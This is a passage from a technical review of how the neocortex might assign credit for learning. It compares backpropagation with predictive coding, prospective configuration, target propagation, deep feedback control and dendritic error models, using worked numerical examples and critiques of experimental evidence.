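Rising activity strengthened the synapses and falling activity weakened them, although both patterns delivered the same number of input pulses. A Hebbian rule that responds only to total activity cannot explain this. Such a rule would also predict the most strengthening at a constant 50 pulses per second, where Jang and colleagues found no net change.

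The difference between rising and falling activity is large, about 3.8 times its standard error. The difference between rising activity and a constant 50 pulses per second is less certain. Calculated from the published averages, it is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.17, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Jang and colleagues also report that the receiving cells often fired less than intended, so a constant 50 pulses per second may not have produced twice the activity of a constant 25. They argue that the overall voltage probably matters more to the synapse than the number of spikes.

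In every condition of the experiment, the sending and receiving sides either both changed or both stayed constant. But learning from an error often requires a synapse to respond when only the receiving cell changes. In the two-synapse network, the input to the first synapse is 1 in both phases, and only the hidden activity rises. A version with steady input and a changing current in the receiving cell would test this case directly.

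The experiment also did not test the enzymes. Jang and colleagues say the molecular basis is still undetermined, and they offer competition between CaMKII and DAPK1 as one possibility. If this explanation is right, blocking DAPK1 should prevent the synapse from weakening after activity falls, and should cause constant activity to strengthen it.

Most importantly, the experimenters supplied both states of activity themselves. They had cut away area CA3, the usual source of the input, and the cell received no feedback about the effects of its activity. The results therefore support the last step of the theory, in which a synapse converts a change in activity into a change in strength. They don't show that cortical feedback produces the right changes in activity, so Jang and colleagues overstate the results when they call them critical support for the hypothesis that the neocortex learns by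 backpropagation.

### Does only this theory suffice?

O'Reilly argues that an adequate theory must approximate a learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, use known circuits of the neocortex and related structures, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He concludes that only the temporal derivative model meets all three criteria, a claim he calls deliberately provocative.

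O'Reilly considers backpropagation the only candidate on the first criterion. It has a far better record than any rival, but the largest AI models learned by backpropagation itself, not by comparing two states of activity. O'Reilly's group has used its own method to train networks of spiking neurons on a range of cognitive tasks. This shows that the method works, but not that it scales as backpropagation does. An approximation of backpropagation can perform much worse than the original, as feedback alignment did on ImageNet.

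O'Reilly's 2001 paper *Generalization in interactive networks* reports that networks of this kind, in which activity flows both ways, generalize poorly to new combinations of familiar features because they tend to fall into states they have already learned. Adding inhibitory competition and some Hebbian learning fixed the problem. O'Reilly now calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" as the way the cortex trains its deep networks. The two positions are compatible, but they suggest that following an approximate gradient isn't enough by itself.

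The theory is most attractive on the second criterion. The two kinds of input to the pulvinar are well documented, and so are the excitatory connections running both ways between cortical areas. But this anatomy doesn't establish that one input carries a prediction and the other its outcome, or that the connections between individual cells are symmetric enough for contrastive Hebbian learning. The theory's timing has changed since *Deep Predictive Learning*, an earlier version by O'Reilly, Wyatte and Rohrlich, which put successive predictions 100 milliseconds apart. Bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds fit either version, so they are weak evidence for the current one.

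The account of the chemistry is specific enough to test, which is an advantage over many rivals. But it depends on CaMKII responding faster than DAPK1, which O'Reilly presents as a condition, not a finding. The theory has a proposal for each of his three levels, but there is not yet enough evidence to exclude other theories. O'Reilly calls for more experiments to decide between the possible ways of implementing error-driven learning.

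Experimenters could record the same cortical neurons in an awake animal through a prediction and its outcome, and test whether each neuron's change in activity predicts how its synapses change. Experiments in slices can't test this. The experimenters would also need to know how each neuron affects the outcome, because attention, movement or surprise could also change its activity. If the change is an error signal, it should reverse direction when the neuron's effect on the outcome reverses.

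## Predictive coding and target learning

Predictive coding networks have separate cells that compute errors, unlike O'Reilly's temporal derivative model. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed the best-known version in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex. In their model, each area predicts the activity of the area below it, and the lower area sends up only the difference between its actual activity and the prediction. Other researchers later turned this scheme into a general method for training networks.

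Many researchers now count predictive coding as a form of target learning, in which feedback drives neurons toward a desired activity and the synapses then learn to produce that activity without that feedback.

### Value neurons and error neurons

A predictive coding network has two kinds of unit. Value neurons hold the network's activity, x. Each has a partner, an error neuron, whose activity ε is the difference between x and the prediction from the previous layer:

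```
error neuron:     ε_l = x_l − W_l f(x_{l−1})
settling:         Δx_l = γ [ −ε_l + f′(x_l) ∘ (Wᵀ_{l+1} ε_{l+1}) ]
weight change:    ΔW_l = η ε_l f(x_{l−1})ᵀ
```

While the network settles, each value neuron's own error neuron pulls it back toward the value the previous layer predicted, and the next layer's error neurons push it toward an activity that would have predicted that layer better. Settling reduces the sum of the squared errors, and γ sets the size of each step. The weights change only after settling, by a Hebbian rule that multiplies the activities of the two cells the synapse connects.

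To train the two-synapse network, one clamps the input to 1 and the output to the target of 2. The hidden activity then moves like this if γ is 0.1:

| Step | Hidden activity | Error at the hidden unit | Error at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Settled | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At 0.9 the two influences cancel. As in the earlier example with the output held at 2, w1 changes by 0.4 and w2 by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, each multiplied by the learning rate. Predictive coding therefore raises w1 about 2.2 times as fast as w2, while backpropagation raises it four times as fast.

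These networks are more flexible than ordinary ones because different units can be clamped for different tasks. The survey *Predictive Coding* (2022) describes networks that can use the same weights to classify a pattern, generate one or complete a remembered one. It also reports that the method works on any arrangement of connections, including loops.

### When the two methods agree

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that the weight changes of predictive coding can approximate those of backpropagation. In the two-synapse network, the settled errors of 0.4 and 0.2 are in the same 2-to-1 proportion as backpropagation's, though a fifth the size. The weight changes are in a different proportion from backpropagation's because the hidden activity has moved from 0.5 to 0.9 by the time it multiplies the second error. If the target were 1.01 instead of 2, the hidden activity would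 settle at 0.504, and w1 would change 3.97 times as much as w2, close to backpropagation's ratio of 4. Pulling the output only weakly toward the target, as equilibrium propagation does, has the same effect.

The errors in larger networks also settle to backpropagation's product of weights and slopes, but Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, showed that the slopes are evaluated at the settled activity rather than the forward-pass activity. The two are identical only if every error is zero, in which case the network has nothing to learn.

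A network can learn well even when its weight changes do not follow the backpropagation gradient. Rosenbaum trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, with 20 steps of settling per update, and it did about as well as with backpropagation. Its weight changes did not match the gradient, and in the first two layers they still differed substantially with more than 100 steps. The method failed to converge on a six-layer network for small colour photographs, but Kerjan and colleagues' later ImageNet result shows that this was not a general limit.

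Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley obtained an exact match in 2020 using what they called the fixed prediction assumption, which holds every prediction at its forward-pass value while the activities settle. In the two-synapse network, the predicted output stays at 1, so the output error also stays at 1. The hidden activity settles at 2.5, which is 2 above its prediction. The weight changes are then 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, as in backpropagation.

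But a hidden activity of 2.5 would produce an output of 5. The error neuron must instead keep using the hidden unit's activity from before settling began, so the circuit needs a memory of that earlier activity. Predictive coding was attractive partly because it seemed not to need such a memory.

In 2020, Yuhang Song and colleagues found another exact version, in which settling stops after a few steps. If γ is 1, w2 can change at the start, when its error is 1, and w1 can change one step later, when the hidden activity has jumped to 2.5. This again gives 0.5 and 2, but the circuit now needs a clock to time each layer's learning.

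Rosenbaum showed that predictive coding with fixed predictions is the same algorithm as a direct implementation of backpropagation, and asked why anyone should consider it more biologically plausible. In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) proved that the versions of predictive coding then in use could not run faster than backpropagation on the same problem. They also thought it unclear whether those versions were any more local than modern proposals for backpropagation in the brain.

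Zahid and colleagues also pointed out that the networks in these comparisons reverse the direction of prediction in Rao and Ballard's theory. In the theory, higher areas predict lower ones, so predictions travel down and errors travel up. A network that learns to label images predicts the label from the image, so its predictions travel up and its errors travel down. The anatomical evidence for predictive coding mostly supports Rao and Ballard's arrangement, which fits the common view that forward connections drive cells strongly and feedback connections modulate them. But networks with that arrangement have done badly as classifiers. Zahid and colleagues knew of none that got more than 80% of handwritten digits right. The anatomical and performance evidence therefore support different models.

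### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the mismatch with backpropagation is an advantage. Earlier work treated the shift in activity during settling as an unwanted side effect and tried to suppress it. Song and colleagues let the shift run to completion and call the result prospective configuration. The activity first moves to the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

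In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Backpropagation weakens the connections that lead from the sight of the river to the sound of water. Some of those connections also lead to the smell of salmon, so the bear's expectation of the smell weakens too.

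One can put numbers on this with a single hidden unit, which the river excites and which predicts both the sound and the smell. All three weights are 1, so every activity is 1, and the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. When the outputs are clamped to these targets, the hidden activity settles at 0.67. The sound prediction is now 0.67 too high and the smell prediction is 0.33 too low, so the synapse for the smell strengthens even though its original prediction was correct. With learning rates that lower the sound by the same amount, one update gives:

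| | Hidden activity | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The stronger smell synapse has made up for most of the fall in hidden activity. Song and colleagues define target alignment as the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the outputs moved and the direction of the target. In this example, it is 0.88 for backpropagation and 0.99 for prospective configuration. Gradient descent follows the steepest decrease in error in the space of weights, but it computes each weight's change as if the others were fixed. When they all change together, the outputs can move in a direction other than the target's.

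In the simulations of Song and colleagues, target alignment fell as networks trained by backpropagation got deeper, but it stayed much higher with prospective configuration. A 15-layer network also learned to classify images in fewer updates with prospective configuration. The advantage was largest under conditions that resemble an animal's life, such as learning from one example at a time, from few examples, or while the meaning of the outputs kept changing. In one test, networks alternated between learning two sets of five kinds of clothing, and those using prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other. Networks using prospective configuration also earned more reward in three standard reinforcement learning tasks. Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer.

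Song and colleagues counted weight updates, though, and each update of prospective configuration includes a whole period of settling, which is slow on a graphics processor. They point to incremental predictive coding, which changes the weights at every step of settling and runs about as fast as backpropagation. Oh notes that this method only approximates backpropagation, whereas the exact versions are equivalent to it. The number of updates may still be the right measure for an animal, because another half second of neural activity is easier for it than another experience to learn from. The tests were also small by current standards, with CIFAR-10 the largest image task.

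### Comparisons with learning data

Song and colleagues then tried to reproduce experiments in which people seem to infer something hidden before they learn. In one, participants moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, participants had a single trial with a red background and the force previously paired with blue. On the next blue trial their movements had changed, as if they had inferred the blue context from the force alone.

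The model had one hidden neuron for each context. During the odd trial, blue was absent, so the neuron for blue was silent in the forward pass. Backpropagation multiplies each weight change by the sending neuron's activity, so it did not change that neuron's outgoing weights. In the settling network, the familiar force activated the neuron for blue through its existing connection, and its weights then changed. Larger networks with general connections gave the same result.

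In another experiment, people had their brains scanned while they chose between two options. One was rewarded more often, and which one it was changed from time to time. A signal in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked how much reward a person expected. After an unrewarded choice, the signal fell if the person chose the same option again but rose if they switched, so the missing reward had raised their expectations of the other option. A small network with one hidden neuron representing which option was better reproduced this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation.

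These fits are good evidence that feedback changes people's estimate of the situation before, or while, they learn from it. They are weaker evidence about how synapses change, because Bayesian models that don't include synapses had already explained the data. The backpropagation model, which fit less well, was also a feedforward network, whose hidden activity never responds to the outcome. A recurrent network that receives the outcome as an input could infer the context through its activity, and backpropagation can train such a network. A fairer comparison would test both learning rules in networks that can infer context this way.

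Prospective configuration also inherits the weight transport problem, because the settling equation contains Wᵀ. Song and colleagues' answer amounts to the Kolen–Pollack method.

### Target propagation

Target propagation is older than these methods and computes the desired activity directly. Yann Le Cun described an early form in 1986. Each layer receives a target for its own activity, which comes from passing the next layer's target through an approximate inverse of the forward step:

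```
simple target:         ĥ_l = g(ĥ_{l+1})            g ≈ inverse of the forward step
difference correction: ĥ_l = h_l + g(ĥ_{l+1}) − g(h_{l+1})
weight change:         ΔW_l ∝ (ĥ_l − h_l) h_{l−1}ᵀ
```

In the two-synapse network, the forward step doubles the hidden activity, so the inverse halves the output. An output target of 2 therefore gives the hidden unit a target of 1. The hidden unit is at 0.5, so w1 increases by 0.5. If w2 is −2 and the output target is 0, the hidden target is 0 and w1 decreases by 0.5. Both changes have the right sign, even though the feedback connections never copy w2. These connections learn the inverse by learning to reconstruct a layer's activity from the activity of the next layer.

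A learned inverse is usually imperfect. Suppose it adds 0.2 to everything, so that g(y) = 0.5y + 0.2. An output target of 2 then gives a hidden target of 1.2 instead of 1. If the current output of 1 were already correct, the hidden unit would get a target of 0.7 instead of its current 0.5, and learning would make the output wrong. The difference correction, which Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues introduced in 2015, subtracts the inverse's reconstruction of the current hidden activity, 0.7, and adds the actual activity, 0.5. The hidden target is then 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 1, and it stays at 0.5 when the output is already correct.

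Backpropagation multiplies the error by w2, giving 2, which measures how sensitive the error is to the hidden activity. Target propagation divides the error by w2, giving 0.5, which is how far the hidden activity must move to remove the error. Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation*, connect target propagation to Gauss–Newton optimisation, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Such methods often need fewer steps, since the slope alone doesn't determine how far to move.

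The inverse is ambiguous when a layer is much smaller than the one before it. Ten output units cannot specify the activity of 1,000 hidden units, because many hidden patterns produce the same output. Meulemans and colleagues identified this as a basic weakness of the difference correction and proposed another way to train the feedback. Bartunov and colleagues had suspected a similar problem after their ImageNet tests.

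### Deep feedback control

Deep feedback control, from Benjamin Grewe's group in Zurich, replaces the inverse with a controller that works like a thermostat. It compares the output with the target and keeps adjusting a feedback signal c until the two agree:

```
activity:        τ dv/dt = −v + W r_prev + Q c      r = f(v)
weight change:   ΔW ∝ ( f(v) − f(W r_prev) ) r_prevᵀ
```

The feedback weights Q carry the control signal c to every neuron. The weight change depends on the difference between a neuron's activity under control and the activity its forward input alone would cause, so a synapse stops changing once the two match.

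Suppose that in the two-synapse network the controller adds 2c to the hidden unit and c to the output. The output reaches 2 when c is 0.2. The hidden activity is then 0.9, and the weight changes are 0.4 and 0.18, the same as in predictive coding. Song and colleagues mention this equivalence for one form of the method. However, the equivalence depends on Q. If Q made the controller add −0.3c to the hidden unit instead, the controller could still force the output to 2, but the hidden activity would fall to −0.25 and w1 would change in the wrong direction.

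So Q has to learn as well. A little noise in the hidden unit changes the output, and the controller counteracts the change. If w2 is 2, a small increase in the hidden unit's activity makes c go down. An anti-Hebbian rule, which strengthens a synapse when the activity on its two sides changes in opposite directions, then makes the feedback weight positive. This resembles the weight mirror, but uses the controller's response in place of the noisy output.

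Another difficulty is explaining how a neuron would compare its activity with and without feedback. *Learning cortical hierarchies with temporal Hebbian updates* (2023) proposes comparing earlier and later activity instead, using a rule that multiplies the sending cell's activity by the rate at which the receiving cell's activity changes. This is a firing-rate version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires just after. With this rule, a network with three hidden layers learned to recognize handwritten digits about as well as it did with backpropagation.

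The weight changes in that network correlated more closely with backpropagation's (R² = 0.966) than with those of the original deep feedback control (0.804). When the researchers converted the firing rates into random spikes, the correlation between the rate rule and spike-timing plasticity was very weak (0.008), although averaging over many spike trains would help. Even perfect measurements of synaptic change might therefore fail to distinguish target learning from backpropagation, and measuring activity during learning seems more promising.

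### The evidence from mouse cortex

De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), from Grewe's group, conclude in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* that the neocortex does not use backpropagation. Their model starts with a single synapse, which strengthens or weakens depending on its calcium level. They built this synapse into a model pyramidal neuron with a cell body and an apical dendrite, which interact through calcium spikes, bursts, and spikes that travel back into the dendrite.

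The model predicted that feedback to the apical dendrite guides changes at the basal synapses by keeping the cell's voltage raised, and that it also makes the cell fire faster. *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024) reports that recordings from layer 5 cells in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed both predictions. The faster firing is hard to reconcile with models in which feedback changes synapses without changing activity, but it is consistent with the hypothesis of Lillicrap and colleagues, in which feedback changes activity.

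The group then built networks of these neurons and compared them with recordings that Nguyen and colleagues had published in 2024. Five mice watched one of two images for two seconds, then a grey screen for 58 seconds, while a microscope recorded thousands of cells in the lateral visual cortex. During the grey periods, groups of cells sometimes fired together in patterns that resembled the response to an image, events called reactivations. De Haan reports that activity before and during reactivations matched the simulations of target learning but not those of backpropagation.

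Beumer (2025) explains the reasoning in *Credit Assignment in Cortex*, a master's thesis that Grewe co-supervised. Backpropagation's feedback is a small correction, so a network should be in nearly the same state when it learns as when it perceives. Target learning moves the network to a different state. If reactivations are when the cortex learns, backpropagation predicts that they should resemble the response to the image, while target learning predicts that they should differ from it.

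They differed. The responses to the two images resembled each other more than either resembled its own reactivations. To check that reactivations have to do with learning, Beumer also trained classifiers to predict whether each neuron's next response to an image would be stronger or weaker than its last one:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Last response minus the one before | 66% |
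| Last response minus a reactivation | 75% |
| A reactivation alone | 61% |
| Last response minus a reactivation assigned to the other image | 78% |

Responses to the images did not predict changes in the reactivations. Beumer concludes that reactivations drive learning and that how the cortex works is compatible with target learning but not with backpropagation.

Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a neuron's responses are normally distributed around a fixed level and vary only at random, with no learning. An unusually strong response will then tend to precede a weaker one. The difference between the last two responses would predict the direction of the next change 67% of the time, and the difference between the last response and the neuron's usual level would predict it 75% of the time, very close to the observed 66% and 75%. Reactivations may have helped the classifier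 only by roughly indicating how active each neuron usually is, which would also explain why reactivations of the wrong image worked as well. Chance would not explain the 61% for reactivations alone.

Beumer acknowledges other weaknesses. The mice had no task and got no reward, so the changes in their responses may have been habituation. The method for detecting reactivations also found them in the half hour before the mice first saw the images, and a classifier could not reliably tell which image a reactivation belonged to. The microscope recorded cells in layers 2 and 3, while the theories mostly concern layer 5.

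A deeper problem is that the comparison counts against backpropagation only if reactivations are the learning phase, which is the least certain step in the prediction. In both theories, feedback acts on a network that is still processing its input or has just done so. During a reactivation, no image is present, so the forward input differs from the input during perception. We would expect a low similarity between responses and reactivations if reactivations had nothing to do with either kind of learning.

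The group's full argument is in a 2024 preprint by Vilimelis Aceituno, de Haan, Loidl and Grewe, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet. The two conference abstracts give the conclusions without numbers. For now, the slice recordings support the argument better than the recordings from living mice, which are weak evidence.

It may not be possible to decide cleanly between backpropagation and target learning. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a circuit in which a single parameter sets how strongly the error affects neural activity. The circuit learns as backpropagation does when the parameter is small, and it performs target learning when the parameter is large. If the cortex has such a circuit, researchers should measure how much feedback changes its activity during learning.

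### The dispute over error neurons

That circuit and standard predictive coding both need cells that carry errors, and O'Reilly doubts that the neocortex has them. In his view, such theories require separate populations of cells for activity and errors, and separate pathways for signals going up and down. Cortical cells are so interconnected that the signals would probably mix. He cites two reviews, from 2018 and 2020, as finding no significant evidence of such a division. He also objects that in the standard theory only errors travel forward beyond the first stage, although cells in higher areas clearly respond to things like faces, whether or not they are expected.

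The last objection applies to Rao and Ballard's arrangement but not to the networks that learn to label images, in which value neurons send activity forward and errors travel back. Those networks still need the separate cells and pathways, however.

Many cortical cells respond to a mismatch between what an animal expects and what it senses. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener let mice run through a virtual corridor that moved as they ran. When the scene froze, some cells in the primary visual cortex fired strongly. They responded much less when the scene froze in a film that the mouse did not control, so the mismatch with the mouse's own movement mattered more than the change in the picture. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* presents a model of cortical layers whose prediction errors resemble such responses in layers 2/3 and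 5.

Mismatch signals can also travel down the cortical hierarchy. In marmosets, *Change detection in the primate auditory cortex through feedback of prediction error* traced responses to an unexpected tone from a higher auditory area to lower ones, where the signals appear to reach the apical dendrites near the cortical surface. The researchers think this feedback could support learning similar to backpropagation, but they have not tested whether it changes any synapses.

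To identify an error neuron, experimenters would have to show that the cell stays near its baseline when its preferred stimulus appears exactly as expected. A burst of activity at a surprising moment isn't enough, because in O'Reilly's model ordinary cells also change their activity then.

Even a real mismatch cell might not carry the error signal required for learning. A mismatch is the difference between an expected and an actual sensation, while backpropagation's error signal for a hidden neuron depends on how that neuron affects the output, and the two can differ. When Rosenbaum examined trained predictive coding networks, large prediction errors did not necessarily correspond to surprising features of the input. A cell that fires when the corridor freezes is therefore a candidate for the error neuron in Rao and Ballard's theory, but it is much weaker evidence for an error neuron that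 trains a deep network on a task.

The error also doesn't need its own cell. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists several other ways to keep feedback from interfering with sensory signals, and uses dendritic target propagation, which keeps the two in different parts of the same neuron.

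## Error signals in the dendrites of cortical neurons

A pyramidal neuron can keep feedback separate from its own activity because feedback and input from earlier stages arrive at opposite ends of the cell. Axons from earlier stages mostly reach the basal dendrites and the area around the cell body, while many feedback axons end in the tuft, the thin branches at the top of the apical dendrite. In a layer 5 cell, the tuft can be more than half a millimetre from the cell body. A small voltage change in the tuft fades on its way to the cell body, so weak feedback hardly affects whether the cell fires.

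Strong feedback to the dendritic tuft of a cortical neuron does affect the cell's firing. In 1999 Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann found in slices of rat cortex that input near the tuft could set off a long calcium spike if it coincided with an ordinary spike travelling up from the cell body. The calcium spike then made the cell fire a burst. Around the same time, Konrad Körding and Peter König proposed that such dendritic events could control how the synapses near the cell body change.

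Feedback reaches these dendrites in living animals. In *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) mapped connections from a higher visual area of mice to the primary visual cortex. Feedback tended to suppress cells that represented the same part of the scene as its source and to excite cells that represented a different part. The apical dendrites combined the excitatory feedback nonlinearly, as they would if it triggered events within the dendrites. But the mapping doesn't show whether the feedback carries errors.

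Separate dendrites let a neuron receive two signals without mixing them, but the neuron has only one axon. In a deep network, it must send its activity forward and also pass an error to the layer below. The models differ most in how they do this.

### Plateau potentials and cancelling inhibition

Jordan Guerguiev, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards built one of the first deep networks of this kind in 2017. Each hidden neuron had a separate apical compartment, which received feedback and had little or no effect on the cell's spikes. The network ran once without the correct answer and once with it, and each run ended with a plateau potential in the apical dendrite. The error was the difference between the two plateaus:

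```
plateau:         σ(average apical voltage)
error:           plateau with the answer − plateau without it
weight change:   Δw ∝ error × slope × input
```

Suppose the feedback weight in the two-synapse network is 2. The output is 1 without the answer and 2 with it, so the apical voltage rises from 2 to 4. If the plateau equalled the voltage, the error would be 2, as in backpropagation. The S-shaped curve σ compresses this to 0.10, which has the right sign but is much too small. The actual model had random, fixed feedback weights. It learned to recognise handwritten digits, and did better with two hidden layers than with one.

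This scheme needs two phases, and each neuron has to store its first plateau until the second. João Sacramento, Rui Ponte Costa, Yoshua Bengio and Walter Senn removed both requirements in 2018 by adding local inhibitory cells. These cells learn to use their own layer's activity to predict the feedback to the apical dendrite and cancel it there. If a teaching signal changes the output, the inhibition no longer matches the feedback, and the difference serves as the error signal.

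In the two-synapse network, an output of 1 excites the hidden unit's apical dendrite by 2, and the inhibition subtracts 2. If a teaching signal pushes the output to 1.1, the excitation rises to 2.2, leaving a mismatch of 0.2, which is w2 times the push, as backpropagation requires. The mismatch also slightly raises the hidden unit's activity. Any layer below receives this rise as unexpected feedback, so the unit passes its error on through its ordinary axon.

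However, the inhibitory synapses have to learn faster than the forward ones, so that inhibition keeps up as the output changes. After the first step of backpropagation, the hidden activity is 0.7 and the output is 1.435. If the feedback weight is still 2, the excitation is 2.87. Inhibition that had not yet adjusted would subtract only 2.80, leaving a false error of 0.07 even without a teaching signal. By comparison, the true error would be 0.11 if the teaching signal again closed a tenth of the gap to the target.

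### Bursts

Alexandre Payeur, Guerguiev and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a neuron sends two signals through one axon by varying how often its spikes come in bursts. They count a single spike or a burst as one event. The rate of events carries the forward signal, and the fraction of events that are bursts carries the feedback:

```
forward signal:   event rate
error:            P − P̄      P = fraction of events that are bursts
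                             P̄ = recent average of P
weight change:    Δw ∝ (P − P̄) × event rate × recent input
```

If 20% of a neuron's events are normally bursts, feedback that raises the share to 30% signals a positive error and feedback that lowers it to 10% signals a negative one. A synapse could detect the difference because a burst lets in more calcium than a single spike.

The receiving neurons must separate the two signals. Some synapses weaken briefly after each spike, so they respond to a burst much as they do to a single spike and transmit mainly the event rate. Others strengthen during a burst, so they favour bursts. In the model, forward connections use the first kind of synapse and feedback connections use the second. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* objects that this scheme depends heavily on synapses filtering the signals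 cleanly, while the changes in strength measured in real synapses are more moderate and more varied. In the same paper, Galloni and colleagues also note that nobody has shown whether the burst models still learn when no synapse can switch between excitation and inhibition.

Bursts are also a noisy code. Distinguishing a burst fraction of 30% from one of 20% by two standard deviations takes about 64 events. A neuron with 10 events per second would need more than six seconds to produce that many, though 64 similar neurons could together produce them in a tenth of a second. Payeur and colleagues relied on such groups of neurons. Their spiking simulation solved only a small logical problem, and they used a simplified model without spikes for large image sets.

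In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea by having separate feedback pathways control the balance of excitation and inhibition in the dendrite, which controls burst-dependent plasticity. Their networks learn continuously, without a separate learning phase, and can handle complex images and reward-based tasks. Li and Benna (2026) also extend it, but replace bursts with oscillations. One dendrite responds to the slow part of its input, which carries the activity, and another to the fast part, which carries the error. On small image tasks, their model learned about as well and as quickly as backpropagation.

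### Dendritic target propagation

Galloni and colleagues also compute the error as feedback minus local inhibition, but in a network with more realistic cell types. Each of its two hidden layers has 500 excitatory cells, 50 inhibitory cells that target cell bodies and 50 that target dendrites. Synapses cannot switch between excitatory and inhibitory, a constraint that the circuit in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* does not yet meet.

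```
dendrite:        d = feedback from the layer above − local inhibition
activity:        rises or falls with d, unless the cell is silent
weight change:   Δw ∝ d × input, unless the cell is silent
```

The change in activity carries the error to the next layer down, as in the model of Sacramento and colleagues. A silent cell doesn't learn or pass anything on, so the network accounts for both uses of the slope f′.

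The network learned to classify handwritten digits from at most 50,000 images, each shown once. On a second task, sorting points that lie on intertwined spirals, its accuracy was comparable to backpropagation's. When the inputs to the inhibitory cells that target dendrites kept their random starting strengths, the inhibition failed to cancel ordinary feedback, the weight changes pointed far from the gradient, and the network classified digits poorly. Training those inputs with a simple Hebbian rule largely corrected these problems.

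Several rules for the forward synapses worked about equally well. One changed weights in proportion to d, another compared activity before and after the teaching signal, and a third was behavioural timescale plasticity. This third rule sometimes moved weights in the opposite direction from backpropagation, yet the network still learned well. A rule that depended only on the cell's activity, with no error term, did worse.

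The simulation is not fully continuous. Activity settles for 15 time steps before the answer arrives, and the dendrites then compare the new feedback with inhibition left over from before it arrived. Part of the circuit must therefore hold its old state while the rest changes.

Most of the results also used feedback weights that mirrored the forward ones. Both sets of weights are excitatory, so their signs always match, but fixed random feedback still drifted out of alignment during training. A local rule that compared the upper cell's activity before and after the answer kept the feedback and forward weights better aligned. The feedback ignores a hidden cell's effects through inhibitory cells, which can be the opposite of its direct effect.

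### Dendritic Localized Learning

In *Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the cell body compares the neuron's forward input u, held in the basal dendrite, with an expected value x, held in the apical dendrite. The error is x − u. A separate set of feedback weights, Θ, replaces the transposed forward weights.

They set three conditions for biological plausibility: forward and feedback weights that differ, errors computed locally, and no separate learning phase. They then compared their method with backpropagation on four sets of small images. The columns below give the accuracy of fully connected and convolutional networks.

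| Images | Fully connected: dendritic | Fully connected: backpropagation | Convolutional: dendritic | Convolutional: backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.5% | 88.5% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 56.6% | 60.9% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 45.9% | 48.7% | 70.9% | 75.1% |

The method lags further behind on some sequence tasks. A recurrent network trained with it correctly predicted the next character in the Harry Potter books 33.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for backpropagation and 38.8% for predictive coding. At forecasting electricity use, the method did about as well as backpropagation.

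Lv and colleagues report the best accuracy of any method that meets all three conditions, but some of the methods they compared it with seem to have been badly set up. Their convolutional network trained with equilibrium propagation classified 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, which is no better than guessing. Laborieux and colleagues had reached 88.3% with the same learning rule in 2021.

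The rule for Θ is also odd, because in the two-synapse network it would change the feedback weight by −ηΘ times the square of the output error, which shrinks Θ toward zero whatever the value of w2. The rule therefore can't align the feedback weight with the forward weight, and any alignment has to come from changes in the forward weights, as in feedback alignment. The results fit this reading, since freezing Θ at random values worsened performance by only 0.2 points on digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The character-prediction network did fail with frozen feedback, perhaps because shrinking Θ normally keeps errors from exploding over many time steps.

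Lv and colleagues also don't explain how a neuron sends its error to the layer below. In backpropagation, each layer needs the errors of the layer above, not its activities, and the algorithm calculates these errors backward from the output after a forward pass. The model keeps activity and error separate in the dendrites, but it requires a second output to send the error, which real neurons lack unless they use something like bursts.

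All these models reduce a neuron to two or three compartments. Real dendrites branch, and inhibition can act on a single branch by letting current leak out, which weakens nearby excitation. *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment* (Safaai, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) studies networks with such dendrites, where the voltage at each branch affects how a teaching signal from the cell body changes the synapses there.

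### Mice that control a picture with ten neurons

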